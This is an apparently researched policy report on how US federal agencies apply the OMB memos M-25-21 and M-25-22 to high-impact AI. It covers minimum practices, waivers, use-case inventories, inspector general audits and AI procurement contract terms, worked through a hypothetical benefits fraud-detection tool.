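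If the investigators cleared nine in ten of the honest people, 4,410 would keep their payments and 490 would wrongly lose them. But 6,700 reviews at an hour each would keep three or four employees busy all year. An agency that assigned only one person would technically have human oversight, but it would probably make many more than 490 mistakes. OMB did not explain how much time or authority a reviewer needs for the oversight to be "suitable".

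### Human review and appeals

Agencies must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". An agency that already has an appeals process can extend it to decisions made with AI. OMB told agencies to avoid burdening people unnecessarily, but it did not define "timely".

Appeals help only the people who file them. If half of the 490 appealed and all won, 245 honest people would still have lost their benefits, and those who won would have had to wait for their money.

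It is also hard to appeal effectively because agencies no longer have to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them. A writer in PA Times, a public administration magazine, imagines a claimant who misses groceries and rent and "may never know an automated tool shaped the outcome". Other law may still entitle the claimant to a letter about the decision and a hearing, but someone living in a group home who did not know about the tool would have no reason to ask whether the shared address had triggered the flag.

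### Feedback from users and the public

Agencies must give end users and the public a way to comment on the AI, "where appropriate", and use the comments in their decisions about it. OMB suggested, but did not require, watching people use the system, inviting comments in the Federal Register, surveying people after a transaction and holding public meetings.

An anti-fraud unit may well object that public discussion would teach people how to avoid detection. OMB addressed this in 2024 by suggesting that agencies consult a representative group when they couldn't practically consult the people under investigation. The benefits agency could still do that. A legal aid office or group home manager might point out that the tool keeps flagging the same address. Such a complaint could lead the agency to fix the tool, whereas a successful appeal would restore only one person's benefits.

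### How agencies turned the list into procedure

The *Department of Labor Compliance Plan* by Kuppa (2025), the department's Chief AI Officer, describes one of the more demanding processes. A program that wants to use AI reports the proposed use to the Chief AI Officer's staff, who analyze it with the program's managers. Civil rights, privacy, disability, personnel and legal offices, among others, then review the findings. The program and the Chief AI Officer both sign the impact assessment for a high-impact use. If the program and the staff cannot agree, the department does not authorize the use and the program must revise its plans.

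This gives the reviewers more power than M-25-21 requires, since the Chief AI Officer's staff can block a project. Kuppa also addresses the conflict of interest that arises when those staff have helped build a tool. In that case, an outside auditor checks whether the tool complies.

The Department of Transportation relies more on advice and record-keeping. A Safety, Rights, and Security Review Committee advises the department's chief data and AI officer on possible effects, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). Staff must also use a central system to track high-impact determinations, waivers and plans to reduce risks.

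HHS had worked out less by the end of September 2025 and had not yet written its procedure for waiving requirements. Its acting Chief AI Officer would decide whether to grant a waiver for a high-impact use or to pause or stop that use. The department promised to stop using any tool that missed the deadline. Before then, it might ask vendors to update their documents or testing "voluntarily", which suggests that some existing contracts gave it little power to require updates.

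### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must track the certification centrally. It must also let people opt in or out with proper notice "when possible", and apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

Suppose the benefits agency tried its tool on 5,000 claims in one county. It would expect 335 flags, 245 of them on honest claims. Suspending payments on flagged claims could leave 245 honest people without their money, whereas the agency would learn a good deal without affecting any payments if staff only compared the flags with their own decisions. Both would count as pilots under OMB's conditions. OMB also set no maximum size or length, so the Chief AI Officer has to stop a pilot from turning into ordinary use. Letting people opt out makes little sense for fraud detection,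 because those committing fraud would be the most likely to do so.

For a use that is past the pilot stage, the agency can ask for a waiver. The Chief AI Officer may waive one or more practices for a specific application on either of two grounds:

- carrying out the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall
- carrying it out would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"

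After a hurricane, for example, a relief agency might argue that it cannot finish testing a tool before it has to pay thousands of urgent claims. Ordinary expense or inconvenience would be a much weaker argument. The Chief AI Officer must make the decision personally and put it and its basis in writing. The officer must also report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, certify each year that each waiver is still valid, and reconsider it if conditions change significantly.

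Even when AI uses are too sensitive for the public inventory, OMB requires the agency to publish how many of them have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

OMB kept the 2024 test for waivers in its 2025 guidance, so Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, seems to be mistaken when she argues in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that the 2025 test is more permissive. Qualifiers in the practices, such as "appropriate", are probably a bigger loophole than waivers. An agency that decides public feedback on its fraud tool is not "appropriate" does not need a waiver, so it has no waiver to report to OMB or the public.

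### Stopping AI that does not comply

An agency whose high-impact AI does not comply must stop using "the AI functionality", but not the whole computer system around it. The benefits agency would switch off the fraud flags and continue to process claims, so it would need staff who can look for fraud without the tool.

Agencies must also act when AI meets the formal requirements but works badly. In the main part of M-25-21, OMB requires a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and tells agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks. OMB does not define an appropriate level. A tool that is wrong about 73% of the people it flags might be acceptable if each flag leads to a careful review, but not if each flag stops a payment.

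### The year to comply

Agencies had a year to put the practices in place and document them. After the compliance plans of September 2025, they had three more dates to meet:

| Date | What was due |
|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | AI inventories, sent to OMB |
| 28 January 2026 | Public versions of the inventories |
| 3 April 2026 | Documentation of the minimum practices, and public summaries of waivers |

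M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 immediately, so during that year the old practices no longer applied and the new ones were not yet due. An agency already using our fraud tool could have made another 4,900 false flags in that time without missing a deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some agencies had finished on time and others had not. Quinn Anex-Ries, who spoke to FedScoop for the article, had little sympathy for agencies that needed longer, because they had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

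The 2025 timetable was stricter in one respect, because OMB did not carry over the extensions it had offered under M-24-10. An agency that is not ready has to obtain a waiver or stop using the AI.

### What OMB kept, weakened and dropped

Most of the 2024 practices survive in some form:

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Conditions close to real use; no deployment without good results | Tests that reflect expected outcomes | Kept, with less detail |
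| Impact assessment | No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Benefits, impacts, costs and a signature | Kept, without the explicit balancing rule |
| Independent review | By the Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or another suitable office | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the AI | Weakened |
| Monitoring | Human review and new testing at least yearly | Periodic, where feasible | Weakened |
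| Training and oversight | Agencies identify decisions AI may not make without extra oversight | "Suitable" oversight | Kept, in looser terms |
| Discrimination | Tests for significant disparities between groups | Attention to unlawful discrimination | Weakened |
| Appeals | Rights-impacting AI only | All high-impact AI | Extended |
| Public feedback | Consultation with affected communities, for rights-impacting AI only | A way to comment, for all high-impact AI | Weakened, but covers more AI |
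| Notice to people affected | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Opt-out | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Not required | Dropped |

The weaker wording on discrimination could let an agency overlook unequal error rates in the fraud tool. Suppose a fifth of the honest claimants are disabled, and the tool wrongly flags 13% of them but only 3% of everyone else. The average error rate would still be 5%, but disabled people would receive about 2,550 of the 4,900 false flags. In 2024 OMB required agencies to look for this kind of gap. An agency could now report only the average, although a careful one would check anyway because it still has to consider unlawful discrimination.

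What counts as unlawful discrimination is also in dispute. Friedler and Selbst point to Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. They think the order misstates current law. But an agency that followed the president's view might conclude that it didn't need to fix a gap in outcomes between groups.

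The lost right to opt out would have made no difference to these claimants, because M-24-10 did not require an opt-out for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. But agencies did have to tell people about fraud decisions, since OMB specifically listed "deeming a transaction fraudulent" among the decisions that required notice.

### Is the shorter list better?

OMB wanted the "minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy AI, in a form that agencies could understand and carry out. This approach has some merit, because agencies have few people who understand both AI and the program in question, and paperwork takes time those people could spend on testing. Friedler and Selbst suggest that some of the detail in M-24-10 was meant to teach agencies how to assess AI, and that agencies may no longer have needed it by 2025.

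The 2024 results also give some reason to doubt that the longer list worked. The VA reported 145 uses that affected rights or safety, and had extensions for almost all of them. The Justice Department reported 140 and took no extensions, but it wrote "None" every time it had to describe the key risks of a system already in use. Those systems included ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system known for false alarms.

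Asking for less would probably not have helped at the Justice Department, though, because an agency that writes "None" when OMB asks for detail is unlikely to volunteer more when OMB lets it decide how much to provide. Langevin expects discretion to produce uneven protection because agencies differ widely in money and expertise. The Department of Homeland Security already had central AI offices and a review process, while the small Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which works in an area where mistakes can be very serious, was still developing its procedures.

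The argument about burden is strongest for the opt-out, because an agency has to keep a second, human process running for everyone who chooses it. The argument is much weaker for notice, because the benefits agency already writes to people when it cuts off their payments and could add a sentence explaining that software had flagged the claim. Yearly retesting costs more than notice, but the agency could do much of it with the investigators' findings and a random sample of unflagged claims.

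## How agencies have applied the rules

The best public evidence of how agencies apply M-25-21 is the 2025 use case inventory, which OMB compiled from the agencies' own lists and published in April 2026. It has 3,611 entries. Agencies labeled 445 of them high-impact, including 215 from the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

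Press reports differ on how fast the list has grown. Government Executive compared the new total with 1,757 uses in 2024, an increase of 105%. But OMB's consolidated file for 2024 has 2,133 entries, which makes the increase 69%. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) used the 2,133 figure but still said that the total had more than doubled, which is wrong. The 1,757 figure may date from before every agency had reported, though Government Executive gave no source for it. The 2,133 figure is safer because anyone can check it by counting the entries in the file.

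Even 69% is too high an estimate of how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it started listing research projects it used to leave out, a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. Many entries are also not in everyday use, since about 9% are retired and more than half are still pilots or in development.

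### High-impact uses by agency

The proportion of uses that agencies label high-impact varies enormously. The approximate numbers below come from percentages that FedScoop and others published:

| Agency | Uses listed | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | about 113 | 36% |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | about 240 | about 55 | 23% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
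| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Some of this variation is to be expected. The VA runs hospitals, and OMB presumes that AI in medical devices and diagnosis is high-impact. Outside the VA, only 7% of federal AI uses are high-impact. NASA says most of its AI is still in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are strict.

HHS's labeling is harder to explain. In 2024 it labeled four uses rights- or safety-impacting, and none of them has the high-impact label now. The four included ACF Horizons, the family-separation tool, and Scholarship Insight, which would use generative AI to read essays from applicants for health service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS now lists Scholarship Insight as neither high-impact nor presumed high-impact.

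HHS's decision not to label the tool high-impact is difficult to defend, because an applicant could easily lose a scholarship over a low first score, and OMB's definition includes access to education. The tool hasn't been deployed yet, but that can't be the reason, because the only two uses HHS does label high-impact are also in pre-deployment.

### Tracing uses from 2024 to 2025

The flagged share of the inventory fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, but the number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445. These totals can't show whether agencies relabeled their riskier uses. Finding out would require matching individual entries across the two years, and OMB's 2024 file has no identification numbers.

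Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) examined the inventories of 2023 to 2025 in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. They think each year's inventory overwrites the last, much like the text on a palimpsest, a manuscript that has been scraped and written over.

They compared entries only within the same agency. For 2024 and 2025, they first linked 1,162 pairs with identical or nearly identical titles. They then scored the similarity of each remaining pair, weighting the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the bureau at 8%. An algorithm proposed the best set of one-to-one matches, and the first author reviewed the 186 most promising and accepted 170. For example, the author accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, but rejected a match between a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and an "Asset Assessment Tool" at DHS.

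This gave them 1,332 linked uses, or 62% of the 2024 entries. Agencies had labeled 272 of these rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both in 2024:

| Label in 2024 | Linked uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but determined not to be | Not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting only | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 |
| Safety-impacting only | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 |
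| Total | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 |

About 84% of the uses became high-impact, and the other 44 did not. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used a simpler match, by agency and name, and found that 85% kept a high-risk label.

Uses with only one of the two labels in 2024 were more likely to lose it (25%) than uses with both (9%). We would expect this if agencies were mostly reconsidering borderline cases.

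A few uses moved the other way. Of the 1,045 linked uses that agencies had considered neither rights- nor safety-impacting, 13 became high-impact. Agencies placed another 44 in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not to be." They moved 16 uses they had flagged before into the same category, so they aren't using it mainly to demote such uses.

Of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024, 79 are not among those linked in the study, so it doesn't show what happened to them. Agencies may have dropped them, renamed them or merged them with other uses.

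### The reasons agencies gave

The biggest changes were the 28 uses that went straight to "not high-impact". Agencies gave no reason for 18 of them, including all of the VA's. OMB's form requires a justification only when an agency presumes that a use is high-impact and then determines that it isn't.

Agencies across the government have 110 uses in that category and gave a justification for 109. Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts among them, and they suspect that agencies often assessed broad types of AI rather than particular uses. But much of the repetition comes from the Justice Department, which used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, restating OMB's definition and saying that the use doesn't meet it. The other 77 justifications include about 68 distinct texts.

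One of the Justice entries is for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records search product. The department described the product's outputs identically in both years but changed the product's label from rights-impacting to presumed high-impact and excluded. The standard sentence does not indicate why.

Other agencies wrote more, with mixed results:

- DHS said of one matching tool that officers could use the results only for "investigative leads", but it didn't explain how analysts weigh a match.
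- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) said that facial matching at airline check-in was optional for travelers.
- The Energy Department wrote of several uses that it had not yet determined their impact, which is a reason to postpone the label rather than a reason to exclude the use.

DHS also excluded ELITE, a Palantir tool that supplies leads. FedScoop reported that the department argued the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for any serious decision. But an address could be the main reason officers go to one home instead of another, even if it is a poor reason to deport someone, and DHS's explanation doesn't deal with that.

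Friedler told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be easier, but it would also cover many harmless search and drafting tools, and agencies would have to carry out all seven minimum practices for each.

Agencies don't always classify the same or similar tools consistently. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs and Bureau of Prisons both list PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, but only the Office of Justice Programs calls it high-impact. The VA labeled one Vivid medical device high-impact but not a similar group of Vivid devices, although it reported the same output for both.

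### What a blank answer means

Agencies need to answer questions about safeguards only for deployed high-impact uses. Das and colleagues found that 44.9% of the entries for these uses had no answer about potential impacts, and only 18.1% reported established training for the people who operate the AI.

The percentages imply about 227 deployed high-impact uses, of which 102 (44.9%) had no answer about impacts. The VA accounted for 94 of the 102, apparently every high-impact use it had deployed. All other agencies together left only 8 of about 133 blank, or 6%. OMB's file dates from April 2026, and the VA filled in its own inventory around the same time, so the 44.9% mostly reflects the VA's late reporting.

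The result on training is more reliable. About 41 uses had established training, mostly at DHS and the Social Security Administration. That is only 31% of uses even excluding the VA, which also left this question blank. Justice described training as "in progress" for all its uses.

Some agencies' answers are almost as uninformative as blanks. DHS wrote of a résumé-screening tool it had deployed that it would identify the potential impacts during the impact assessment, which M-25-21 requires before deployment. In many of its entries, Justice answered each question about safeguards by saying that the person responsible had relied on the department's governance practices.

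A blank answer does not prove that a safeguard is missing. In 2024 the VA described in some detail the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including laboratory results, medications and patients' race or ethnicity. In 2025 it left those questions blank, though there is no sign that the system changed.

The inventory is therefore good evidence of how agencies label their uses, which questions they skip and what they change from year to year, but not of whether the safeguards work. An agency can truthfully report that it monitors a tool even if the monitoring never catches an error, and training reported as "established" could be a two-day course or a set of slides.

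Das and colleagues acknowledge that they studied agencies' public accounts without observing their practices. They closely read only the entries with the most reporting duties and did not measure how consistently different readers would interpret them, so their counts are more reliable than their conclusions about what agencies meant.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April deadline for the minimum practices, and compared the replies with their updated inventories:

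| Agency | What FedScoop found |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said that it complied and had paused or ended anything that didn't; lists one high-impact use, which removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the answers for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and independent review as incomplete |
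| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published its inventory late and without risk labels |
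| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Listed no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, DHS | Did not reply and had not posted an update |

The deadline had some effect. The VA answered questions it had left blank in January, and at least three departments said or showed that they had stopped using an AI system. But what agencies tell reporters is not always reliable, because NASA's inventory contradicts its spokesperson's statement.

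The five departments at the bottom of the table matter to different degrees, because HHS had no deployed high-impact uses to report on, while Justice and DHS had dozens. These included Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to photograph people and identify them by facial recognition. DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse, since the department had known about the deadline for a year.

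DHS finally updated its inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department had filled in most of the missing answers about safeguards. It also made several changes that removed the need for answers:

- CBP changed its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool from high-impact to presumed high-impact but excluded. It gave no reason and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had already provided.
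- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE deleted its answers as well, all of which had said "in-progress".
- ICE retired the résumé screening tool and Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to estimate whether immigrants would abscond while their cases were pending.

The update also showed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although DHS had listed it in January as not yet deployed. The Transportation Security Administration relabeled a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeals process was not applicable.

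Anex-Ries asked what happened with DHS's tools between April and July. Either the safeguards were in place by the deadline and the department was only late in reporting them, or they weren't and it should have stopped using those tools in April. The new inventory doesn't show which is true.

### Waivers in practice

Agencies have publicly reported few waivers. FedScoop described only one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review. The department also labels the tool not high-impact. If that label is right, the tool didn't need a waiver.

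Langevin reviewed four agencies' compliance plans. The Department of Labor and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency expected to grant no waivers. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had any.

Relabeling a use or calling it a pilot is usually less work than obtaining a waiver, so the small number of waivers is not a sign of near-universal compliance. Anex-Ries expects more waivers as agencies refine their approach, and an increase could be good news if it meant that agencies were admitting which practices they had skipped.

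### Were agencies avoiding the safeguards?

Critics suspect that some agencies relabeled AI uses to avoid the minimum practices. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that HHS's approach might be an "opportunistic reading" of the definition.

The relabeling has several innocent explanations. OMB narrowed its presumption in 2025, so an honest official could reach a different conclusion about the same tool. Some of the 2024 labels were probably too cautious, and it isn't obvious why a general office assistant at Oak Ridge was considered high-impact. Agencies also change what their tools do. Agencies trying to escape the rules on a large scale could have relabeled far more than 44 of the 272 uses. The VA, which had the most work to do, kept 215 uses labeled high-impact.

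The new definition can't have caused the changes in April and July, because agencies had already applied it in the inventories they published from January onward. What had changed by the time Energy and the EPA relabeled uses a few months later was that the deadline had arrived. The deadline may have made officials look more carefully, but in that case the agencies could have briefly explained what they had learned.

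The deleted answers at CBP are less suspicious than they look because the agency had already done at least some of the work, so it had less to gain from a new label. Someone may also have cleared the fields because OMB's form no longer required them. ICE's decision to change its license plate reader to a pilot is harder to excuse, since tools don't normally become pilots after ten months in operation and ICE still hadn't finished the safeguards when it last reported on them.

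It is therefore reasonable to suspect agencies of deliberately avoiding the rules in a few cases, but most of the relabeling can be explained in other ways. OMB could make it much easier to tell which cases are avoidance by requiring a specific reason whenever an agency removes a high-impact label, as Das and colleagues recommend.

### What auditors found

Uses that agencies never labeled high-impact may be a bigger problem. Outsiders can't easily find them in an inventory, but auditors with access to staff and internal documents can.

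The clearest example comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has a large number of high-impact uses. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's inspector general, examined two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff had shared 135 prompts for these tools in an internal app, and 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes about patients or summarizing their care.

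The VA had not labeled either tool high-impact, so it had not applied the minimum practices. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as a medical record entry based on a visit transcript.

The VA did label another tool high-impact, with all the safeguards. That tool, Ambient AI Scribe, listens to appointments and drafts notes. The department might argue that a chat tool's drafts aren't a principal basis for treatment because a doctor checks them, but a doctor can check the Scribe's drafts too.

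The VA's Office of Inspector General cited research in which AI-written clinical notes had a hallucination rate of 1.5%. About 44% of those errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. The inspectors searched the VA's patient safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reporting system had no category for AI and the VA could not tell which records AI had helped to write. The department's health chief agreed to consider applying the Scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to add AI to the safety reports.

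Other agencies may well have the same problem. In 2025 OMB moved common commercial AI into a separate, much shorter inventory. Of the 45 agencies in it, 37 listed Microsoft Copilot. Das and colleagues point out, however, that the form had no questions about the data or oversight involved in particular uses.

The Agriculture Department (USDA) had named a Chief AI Officer and published its compliance plan, strategy and inventory. But its Office of Inspector General found in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) that the department had not put the minimum practices in place by the April deadline. Inspectors asked for the department's reviews of eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, but the department had not carried out or documented those reviews as OMB required.

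The eight were not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how many of USDA's uses are high-impact. But they show that an agency can meet the publishing deadlines without doing the work that the documents describe. The inspectors also found that 73 of the 82 AI uses in operation had started without the required security approval. They blamed the department for putting adoption ahead of controls. USDA accepted all four recommendations and planned to require OMB's impact assessment template for every AI use by the end of September 2026.

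Auditors have repeatedly questioned whether agencies' AI inventories are complete. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general could not verify the department's list because it relied entirely on staff reporting their own uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security check the accuracy of its entries and still lists that recommendation as open.

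The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, none of them high-impact. Six months later, the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). An agency that reports no high-impact uses may have none, or it may have failed to identify them.

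Staff cuts could undermine even the safeguards that agencies set up. In October 2026, a USDA technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Outsiders would struggle to spot this problem because the inventory form doesn't cover how many reviewers a tool has or how long they spend on each case.

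## How the rules reach companies that sell AI to the government

An agency that buys an AI tool has to test it, describe the data behind it and watch for changes. It often can't do this alone, because the vendor usually holds the model and the data and decides when to update them. So the agency has to ask the vendor for what it needs before signing the contract, or write those requirements into it.

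OMB's M-25-21 lets agencies test a purchased tool from the outside, but testing cannot show where the training data came from. The memo also encourages agencies, where practicable, to document the tool's known capabilities and limitations, its intended use, and the origin of the data used to train, fine-tune or operate it. The vendor has to supply most of this information.

A vendor that refuses doesn't violate M-25-21, but it may lose the business because the agency can't keep using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency that asks only after signing has much less leverage. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, includes two examples from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Officials who wanted a tool to help draft disaster mitigation plans used an existing contract because a new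 one would have taken too long. That contract limited the AI terms they could add, so they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Officials in charge of another tool, which assessed storm damage from aerial images, couldn't share its results with state partners because they hadn't obtained the data rights.

FEMA has since retired both tools. The contracts GAO reviewed date from 2018 to February 2025, so they show the problem OMB was trying to solve but can't be used to judge how well its solution works.

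### When M-25-22 applies

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to contracts that result from solicitations, the government's formal invitations to bid, issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo. It also applies when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend an older contract after that day. For new contracts, the solicitation date determines whether the memo applies, although the law firm Wiley counted from the contract's award and put the start at 1 October. If an agency invited bids in August 2025 and awarded a one-year contract in December, M-25-22 would not apply until the agency renewed the contract.

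Like M-25-21, M-25-22 doesn't cover national security systems, most research, work on general testing standards, or AI that an agency examines as a regulator or investigator. OMB also exempted:

- anything bought by intelligence agencies
- common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors
- AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally, when the contract doesn't call for it

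An agency decides whether a product falls under the commercial exemption by asking whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that corrects spelling probably qualifies, but probably not if the agency is buying it mainly for its AI.

### A purchase from start to finish

If the benefits agency buys its fraud-flagging tool under these rules, it first brings together officials who understand purchasing, technology, privacy, civil rights and law, among other fields. They list the likely risks and the reasonably foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, make an initial judgment on whether any of those uses would be high-impact. That judgment is easy for a fraud tool but much harder for a general chat tool, as the Department of Veterans Affairs found when its staff used chat tools to draft notes about patients.

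OMB made this judgment slightly harder with a footnote in M-25-22. The footnote describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a serious decision, whereas M-25-21 says "a principal basis". Only one basis can be primary, so the footnote would cover fewer tools. The footnote also adopts M-25-21's definition of the term, so the broader wording should prevail. A vendor could still cite the footnote when arguing that its product isn't high-impact.

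The law firm HWG (2025) advised vendors to discuss high-impact determinations with agencies and make sure officials know all the relevant facts. This is sensible because the vendor often understands the tool's output best. But the vendor also has much less work to do if a use isn't found to be high-impact, so officials shouldn't rely on its account alone.

In the next stage, market research, OMB wants agencies to consider a wide range of companies, including ones that have never sold to the government, and to see detailed demonstrations in realistic conditions where practicable. It also strongly encourages agencies to specify the results they want instead of the method. The benefits agency could ask for a tool that catches at least 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags no more than 5% of honest ones. It would be unfair to make the vendor promise that a certain share of flags will be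 correct, because that share also depends on how common fraud is.

When practicable, the agency must say in the solicitation whether the planned use is high-impact or is reasonably likely to become so during the contract. It must also tell bidders what documents they will have to provide. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, told contractors to check whether the use is high-impact when deciding whether to bid, because high-impact work brings testing, monitoring and possibly extra requirements from the agency.

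The agency must then test the competing products "to the greatest extent practicable" and look for risks it missed earlier. This takes expertise that agencies may not have. Officials buying a tool to help process veterans' claims told GAO they struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts.

The contract must let the agency monitor the tool regularly, perhaps every quarter or twice a year. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it chose itself, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. The vendor must either give the agency enough access and time to run the tests or run them itself under the agency's close observation and provide detailed results.

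This seems to conflict with M-25-21, which allows an agency to give its test data to the vendor. The benefits agency could satisfy both memos by sending the vendor a batch of claims without saying which were fraudulent, scoring the results itself and using different claims next time. The vendor would also have to promise not to keep the claims.

OMB gave agencies more freedom over updates. It encouraged them to require that each new version meet a performance standard before release, and that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. OMB also said agencies should consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Vendors may include AI that an agency didn't request, as when the General Services Administration (GSA) bought software to track building maintenance and the vendor included a chatbot that wasn't in GSA's requirements.

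Once the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should work with the vendor on how to transfer data and how long the agency will keep access. The benefits agency would need a record of every flag and what investigators concluded about it, because some claimants may still be appealing and the next vendor will need the findings to build or test a replacement.

### Data, ownership and other terms

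For many AI companies, the most important contract term is the limit on training. OMB wants contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using nonpublic agency data, or the tool's output, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The fraud tool's vendor could use this agency's claims to improve the agency's own copy, but not the version it sells to insurers. OMB lists the ban among the terms that agency procedures "should" address, so it is technically a little weaker than it sounds, though a vendor would be unwise to rely on that.

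The contract must clearly state which **intellectual property** the government owns and which the vendor owns. M-25-21 also advises agencies to keep the rights to any improvements to their data, such as cleaning and labeling. Those rights could be valuable to the benefits agency, because labeling thousands of old claims as fraudulent or honest takes a lot of work.

M-25-21 also requires agencies to share custom-developed AI code with the rest of the government, even if they bought it. This includes models and their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. One exception is when a contract forbids sharing, so a vendor that hopes to sell the same custom model to ten agencies needs to negotiate such a restriction before signing.

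Contracts must address **lock-in**, where changing vendors becomes too expensive, but agencies can choose the protections. These include **portability**, which means that an agency can move its data and models to another system, as well as knowledge transfer, agency rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices and licenses. Agencies can also favor bidders that publish uniform prices or don't require a minimum spend. Prices can be a serious problem. Army officials rejected proposals to license AI for combat vehicles at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have totaled more than $500 million a year.

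OMB's policy is to "maximize" the use of American-made AI, consistent with applicable law. OMB set no quota and did not define what makes AI American. M-25-22 doesn't settle, for example, whether a US company's fraud tool would count if it were built on a free model from a Chinese laboratory.

Finally, OMB told agencies to consider the risks of vendors' own use of AI and decide whether to require vendors to disclose it in a particular solicitation. For example, a consulting firm might use a chatbot to write a report that the agency expected people to write. The Department of the Interior (2026) tells its purchasing teams to consider whether to require disclosure even when a purchase falls outside its AI policy.

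### What the fraud tool's vendor would have to supply

The benefits agency may be dealing with more than one company. Suppose the vendor built the model that scores claims, but a subcontractor cleaned and labeled the old claims used to train it. The tool also uses another developer's language model to write a short explanation of each flag for the investigator.

| What the agency needs | What it is for | Who probably has it |
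|---|---|---|
| A description of the old claims and how they were labeled | Impact assessment | The subcontractor |
| Test results, including the share of test claims that were fraudulent | Testing before deployment | The vendor |
| A way to run its own claims through the tool | Testing and monitoring | The vendor |
| The score at which the tool flags a claim, and who can change it | Monitoring | The vendor |
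| Known weaknesses and instructions for investigators | Operator training | The vendor, and the developer for the explanations |
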